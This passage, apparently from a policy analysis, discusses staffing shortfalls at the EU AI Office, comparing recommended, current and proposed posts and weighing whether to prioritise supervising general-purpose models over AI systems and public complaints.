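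Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise models, according to Christoph. The two teams together have 72 staff, some of whom presumably also work on AI systems, the code of practice or guidelines. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks. Even if all 38 went to these teams, they would have 110 staff.

The extra posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027. Recital 29 of the Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources, but neither it nor the new line in Article 64 provides any money. The Commission also cannot charge model makers an annual fee like the one it charges very large platforms.

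The shortage affects the Office's powers over models less than its powers over AI systems. A few specialists can examine the handful of companies that make the most capable models, especially with help from outside experts. Supervising AI systems means dealing with many more products, complaints from the public and requests from national authorities that the Office must answer within four months. Christoph warned in May that these added responsibilities would worsen the shortage. If the Office has to choose, the incidents of 2026 give it a strong reason to put models first, and complaints about chatbots may wait longer.
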